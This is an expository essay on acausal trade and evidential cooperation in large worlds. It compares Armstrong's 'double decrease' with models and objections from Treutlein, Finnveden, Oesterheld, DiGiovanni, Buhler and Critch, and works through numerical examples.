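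It's also unclear how much the agents should pretend not to know. Issawiki's *The Hour I First Believed* raises this problem for a blog post by Scott Alexander, in which superintelligences across many universes agree to replace their own values with an average. Alexander suggests that strong superintelligences might give weak ones extra weight, because they could have been weak themselves. The wiki page leaves open whether this should include a superintelligence that never had any chance of being strong. According to the page, counting every individual equally would also reward those that breed. Deciding how much mathematics the agents should pretend not to know is no easier. In the discussion under Demski's post, participants found no clear point at which an agent has forgotten enough arithmetic to be fair to its counterfactual selves but still knows enough to choose sensibly.

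Armstrong's argument is stronger, at least for agents that care only about what actually happens. The appeal to self-rewriting works for the coin toss because the agent once faced the toss without knowing the outcome. It never faced the question of its own existence that way, unless it was built with a prior that left the question open. Armstrong also points out that an agent that refuses the deal would never have a reason to change its mind, so refusing is stable too. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches conditions under which several kinds of updateless agent keep their properties over time, but this stability can preserve a prior that includes the agent's existence as easily as one that doesn't.

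### When the deal would pay

Armstrong allows two exceptions. In one, an existing agent could profit from honouring the deal if a large network of others had committed to keeping and enforcing it. At q = 0.1, an agent does 0.405 worse under waiting-souls terms than under existing-souls terms, so its expected loss from enforcement would have to be at least that large. If a single distant enforcer also had only a 0.1 chance of existing, that enforcer would have to be ready to withhold or destroy more than 4 units. Enforcement is therefore plausible only if the network is very large or its members are fairly sure that the others exist.

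The other exception applies if worlds in which an agent never existed are real and the agent cares about them. Armstrong regards a deal covering such worlds as ordinary acausal trade, because he sees no philosophical difference between another world and a causally disconnected part of this one.

Suppose there are 100 real worlds, that 10 contain a Clippy and 10 contain a Stapley, and that every Clippy wants paperclips in all 100. If each agent gives 1 unit, the Clippies together lose 10 × 1/2 = 5, and the Stapleys make 10 units' worth of paperclips. The Clippies' net gain is 5, or 0.05 per world. This equals q/2, where q = 0.1 is the share of worlds that contain a Clippy and also the share that contain a Stapley. The agents are certain that their partners exist, so the Clippies gain from giving the full unit even though most worlds contain no Stapley.

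## How much acausal trade to expect

Armstrong expected to find subtle theoretical problems in acausal trade, but by the end of his sequence he thought most of the difficulties were practical. After setting aside infinite worlds and pre-existence deals, he was left mainly with reasons why a trade network might be small, and the double decrease amplifies the effect of each.

### What shrinks a network

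Agents with certain values are hard to trade with. Armstrong imagines an agent that cares about the number of nodes in a network where every node stores the name of every other node. A distant trader could build a second network, but its nodes wouldn't have the names of those in the first, so the agent would gain nothing. An agent that cares about the average quality of something is almost as hard to help, because extra copies can lower the average. If one agent wants more green objects and another wants fewer, the most either can offer may be to stop working against the other. Such agents are also open to extortion, since others can threaten to make the world worse by their standards.

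Agents may also disagree about which deals are fair. Armstrong expects those with the broadest ideas of fairness to join the largest networks, though they will probably profit less from each partner. Designers can also build agents that never trade. And every trader has to guess who else exists, often with very little evidence.

Several networks might form around these differences, and an agent could belong to more than one. Armstrong suggests that it may almost always be better to belong to only one, because of the double decrease or because networks might threaten one another. Under the assumptions used earlier, a single network is most valuable when one gift can help many partners, and has no advantage when each gift makes the next harder to provide, whichever partner receives it.

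Armstrong says there could be so many potential agents that plenty of trade happens anyway, and he thinks the number probably has to be that large to make up for all the guesswork. But a larger number helps only if it brings more real partners, as a bigger universe would. Listing more imaginable agents without expecting more real ones reduces the gain. With separate cost curves, the gain from N possible partners is Nq²/2, where q is the probability that each one is real. An agent that expects a thousand real partners gains 0.5 if there are a million candidates, but only 0.0005 if there are a billion.

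### Treutlein's two types

Treutlein's report is the main formal follow-up to Armstrong's sequence. It models evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), in which an agent cooperates with distant, similar agents because its own choice is evidence about theirs. The LessWrong post *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* distinguishes this from acausal trade, in which one agent acts on the condition that another does. Treutlein sees no principled distinction. In both cases, an agent must work out what others would do while they try to work out what it would do.

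The model has very many players, each in a separate universe. In the examples closest to Armstrong's, players come in two equally common types, and every player has the same resources to divide between the two types' goals. Returns diminish, so a player that has already done a lot for its own goal can do more for the other type's goal than it gives up on its own. The players adopt the Nash bargaining solution, which also maximises the sum of their expected utilities because the two types' positions are symmetric.

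A player that learns its own type takes this as evidence that other players share it. Let q now be the probability it assigns to any other player being of the other type. Trade is largest at q = 0.5, and at q = 0 there is nobody to trade with. A lower q means that more universes contain players who want the same thing, whereas in Armstrong's model it means emptier universes.

With square-root returns, a player's gain from the compromise, as a share of what it would have had otherwise, is √(q² + (1 − q)²)/(1 − q) − 1. Treutlein plots the gains under square-root and logarithmic returns, and the table gives values calculated from the formulas.

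| Belief in the other type (q) | Square-root returns | Logarithmic returns, 100 units of resources | Logarithmic returns, a billion units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41% | 70% | 93% |
| 0.25 | 5.4% | 17% | 30% |
| 0.1 | 0.6% | 3.3% | 9.4% |
| 0.05 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 4.3% |

When q is small, the square-root formula is very close to half the square of q/(1 − q), the odds of the other type. This is Armstrong's q²/2 with the odds in place of the probability, so Treutlein describes the result as reproducing the double decrease.

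With logarithmic returns and a billion units, the gain falls almost in proportion to the odds. At q = 0.1, each player spends a tenth of its resources on the other type, compared with 1.2 percent under square-root returns. That tenth is a hundred million units, which produce almost 90 percent of the utility of the full billion, so most of the second decrease disappears. With only 100 units, trade stops once q falls to 0.01, because the other type's share is then too small to produce any utility.

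Treutlein connects the logarithmic case to Eric Drexler's idea of "Paretotopia", in which everyone cares far more about achieving the gains from cooperation than about getting a larger share of them. In this case, a player that gives away half of its billion units loses only about 3 percent of the utility it could produce for itself. Nobody knows whether distant agents have values like this. An agent that values every paperclip equally doesn't, and it could gain from trade only if others need fewer resources than it does to make paperclips, or if it needs fewer than they do to make what they want.

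### When doubt cancels out

General doubt about whether agents cooperate weakens the case for a compromise less in a very large world, because both the gains and the losses come mostly through other agents. For two types, Treutlein's condition for a worthwhile compromise reduces to qG ≥ (1 − q)L, where G is what an agent's values gain from each cooperating member of the other type, and L is what they lose from each cooperating member of the agent's own type. If every agent is half as likely to cooperate, both sides halve, so whether the compromise is worthwhile doesn't change.

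The following calculation, which Treutlein doesn't do, uses Armstrong's cost curve to show how this changes the double decrease. Suppose half of all agents want paperclips and half want staples, and that one agent's giving makes every other agent certain to give. The best gift is then 1. If one agent's giving makes each of the others only 10 percentage points more likely to give, the best gift is still 1, but the expected gain falls to a tenth. With two agents and q = 0.1, the gift would fall to 0.1 and the gain to a hundredth of its value under certainty. General doubt therefore produces only a single decrease in a large world.

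Now suppose Clippy's choice still determines what the other paperclip maximisers do, but makes the staple maximisers only 10 percentage points more likely to give. The best gift falls to 0.1 and the gain to a hundredth, as in the two-agent case. Both depend on how much influence an agent has over agents with other values, relative to its influence over those that share its own.

Lukas Finnveden's *Asymmetric ECL* reaches the same conclusion with fixed costs instead of rising ones. Alice wants paperclips, which cost her $6 each to make, but she can make staples for $1 each. Bob wants staples, and both items cost him $6 each. Each thinks that joining a deal makes the other 10 percentage points more likely to join. If Alice gives up one paperclip to make six staples, she profits only if Bob makes more than ten paperclips in return. Bob profits only if he makes fewer than 0.6, so no deal benefits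 them both.

Finnveden then supposes that there are many agents like Alice and many like Bob, and that each agent's joining makes others with the same values 20 percentage points more likely to join. If the two groups are the same size, Alice's side benefits if Bob's side makes more than two paperclips for every six staples, and Bob's side benefits if it makes fewer than three. A deal is therefore possible, even though neither side has more influence over the other than before. The relative sizes of the groups affect the terms of the deal but not whether one is possible, because uneven terms can make up for a difference in numbers.

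In this model, rarity alone reduces the gains from trade less than disagreement about which type is rare. In another of Treutlein's examples, with the same diminishing returns as the square-root case, everyone agrees that three quarters of players are of one type and a quarter are of the other. Compromise then raises the common type's expected utility from 0.75 to 0.92 (roughly 23 percent) and the rare type's from 0.25 to about 0.39 (roughly 56 percent). When each type instead thinks that the *other* makes up only a quarter of the players, both gain just 5.4 percent.

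Groups could easily disagree about how common each of them is. Finnveden points out that agents who update on their own existence may reasonably conclude that their own kind is more common. Each group's estimate of how common the other is will then be lower than the other's own estimate, and each offers less. Doubts about the size of the universe, or about how often intelligent life appears, don't cause this disagreement, because they apply to all types alike and cancel out.

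The cancellation also requires many agents for each set of values. Treutlein warns that if there are as many types as players, a player can no longer ignore what it loses in its own universe, and the situation may be more like one with only a few agents. Armstrong's original formula would then be the better guide. Treutlein also assumes that all players share a prior and that agents add up what they value across universes, which total utilitarians do but average utilitarians don't. Dropping the shared prior could reduce the gains further or invalidate the analysis.

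### Do agents with other values decide alike?

Caspar Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017) makes the most developed case for expecting a lot of cooperation. Oesterheld argues that the universe probably contains so many agents that even weak correlations between them are enough to make cooperation worthwhile. Even if 99.99 percent of agents are uncorrelated with us, he writes, a billion correlated agents might remain. If our cooperating makes each of these 1 percent more likely to cooperate, we can expect ten million more to do so. The free riders who also benefit make no difference to the decision.

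An agent can be likely to influence some others even if its chance of influencing any particular one is small. Oesterheld compares this to a box of a million balls, each with an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being blue. Any particular ball is probably not blue, but the box almost certainly contains many blue balls. The LessWrong post on objections notes that this doesn't hold if an agent's influence works either on everyone or on no one, because a small chance of influence is then a bet on an unlikely outcome.

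Oesterheld doesn't discuss the double decrease, but in the earlier formula with separate cost curves, his figures of a billion partners and q = 0.01 give a gain of 50,000. This is a hundredth of the gain from ten million known partners, but still 100,000 times the gain from one certain partner. So Oesterheld's case depends mainly on the number of partners, N. According to Treutlein, weak correlations aren't a problem either, provided that our correlations with agents who share our values are equally weak.

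DiGiovanni disputes that proviso. If an agent's decisions are much more correlated with those of agents who share its values than with those of other agents, a larger universe doesn't help, because it adds to the losses as well as the gains. In Finnveden's example, reducing each side's influence over the other from 10 points to 5 rules out any deal. DiGiovanni thinks the objection holds for humans and early AIs, and probably for advanced superintelligences too.

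Jim Buhler's 2023 post *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio* makes a similar case at length, though he says it doesn't necessarily reflect his current views and that DiGiovanni argues the point better. In the post, he argued that two agents' decisions are linked only if they have compatible decision theories, process information in similar enough ways, and have seen compatible evidence. In his example, Alice after lunch is surely more likely to decide in step with Alice before lunch, who also shares her values, than with a random cooperator from elsewhere in the universe. Buhler compares this to biology, where two animals that look and behave exactly alike probably have a common ancestor. Convergent evolution can also produce similar animals, but less often.

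Buhler also argues that these links are fragile. Alice's mood, or who tells her about ECL, might change her conclusion enough to break the link even with a near-copy of herself. This fragility is a weaker objection to cooperation than it looks, because it affects her links with agents who share her values as well as with those who don't. To the extent that it weakens both equally, it cancels out. The argument from common origins doesn't cancel out, and neither does his further claim that the values of any remaining partners would be almost impossible to predict.

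Oesterheld had already considered the worry that we might be correlated only with near-copies of ourselves. He was sceptical because agents with very different values and ways of thinking can use the same decision theory. Buhler replies that sharing a decision theory isn't enough. The LessWrong post looks for the correlation in a more abstract decision, whether to commit to helping the combined values of everyone you cooperate with. It expresses optimism that many kinds of agents will consider this commitment in similar circumstances. One commenter called this a huge crux and was not convinced.

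The abstract commitment seems the most promising reply to DiGiovanni. A paperclip maximiser and a staple maximiser have little in common when they decide what to manufacture, but they might have much the same reasons for or against a general policy of compromise. However, their correlation may weaken again when they put the policy into practice and have to choose whose values to count and how much weight to give them. Nobody has measured the relevant ratio, and it is hard to see how anyone could.

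### Serving everyone at once

The AI researcher Andrew Critch thinks a civilisation should work out what the whole population of traders would value, rather than search for individual partners. It would then produce that, so that many traders reward it at once. It could work out what they value by reasoning about what others would agree to, which he thinks takes much less computation than simulating civilisations that are simulating it in turn.

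Critch doesn't discuss the double decrease either. In terms of the calculations above, he is disputing how many partners a single gift can help. In the example with a million possible partners and q = 0.001, separate gifts produced a gain of 0.5, while one gift that helped everybody produced a gain of 500,000. A gift that suits everyone would probably suit each recipient less well. But even if each recipient valued it only 1 percent as much as a gift made for them, the gain would be 50. Separate gifts would do equally well only if each recipient valued the shared gift 0.1 percent as much.

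Popular values should also be easier to guess, which raises q. Critch's main candidates for such values are norms about respecting boundaries, such as getting people's consent before entering their home, or getting an alien civilisation's consent before visiting its planet. He expects many civilisations to arrive at these norms by reflecting on what others would accept, and thinks human moral philosophers have been doing something like this for a long time.

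Commenters doubted that anyone on Earth could identify such norms with much confidence. One suggested that most of the traders might be AIs that other civilisations had created by accident, whose preferences would be even harder to guess. Another thought human moral philosophy probably reflects biases particular to humans and to life on Earth. This commenter wrote that, for all we know, most civilisations hate logarithmic spirals and there is a norm against them.
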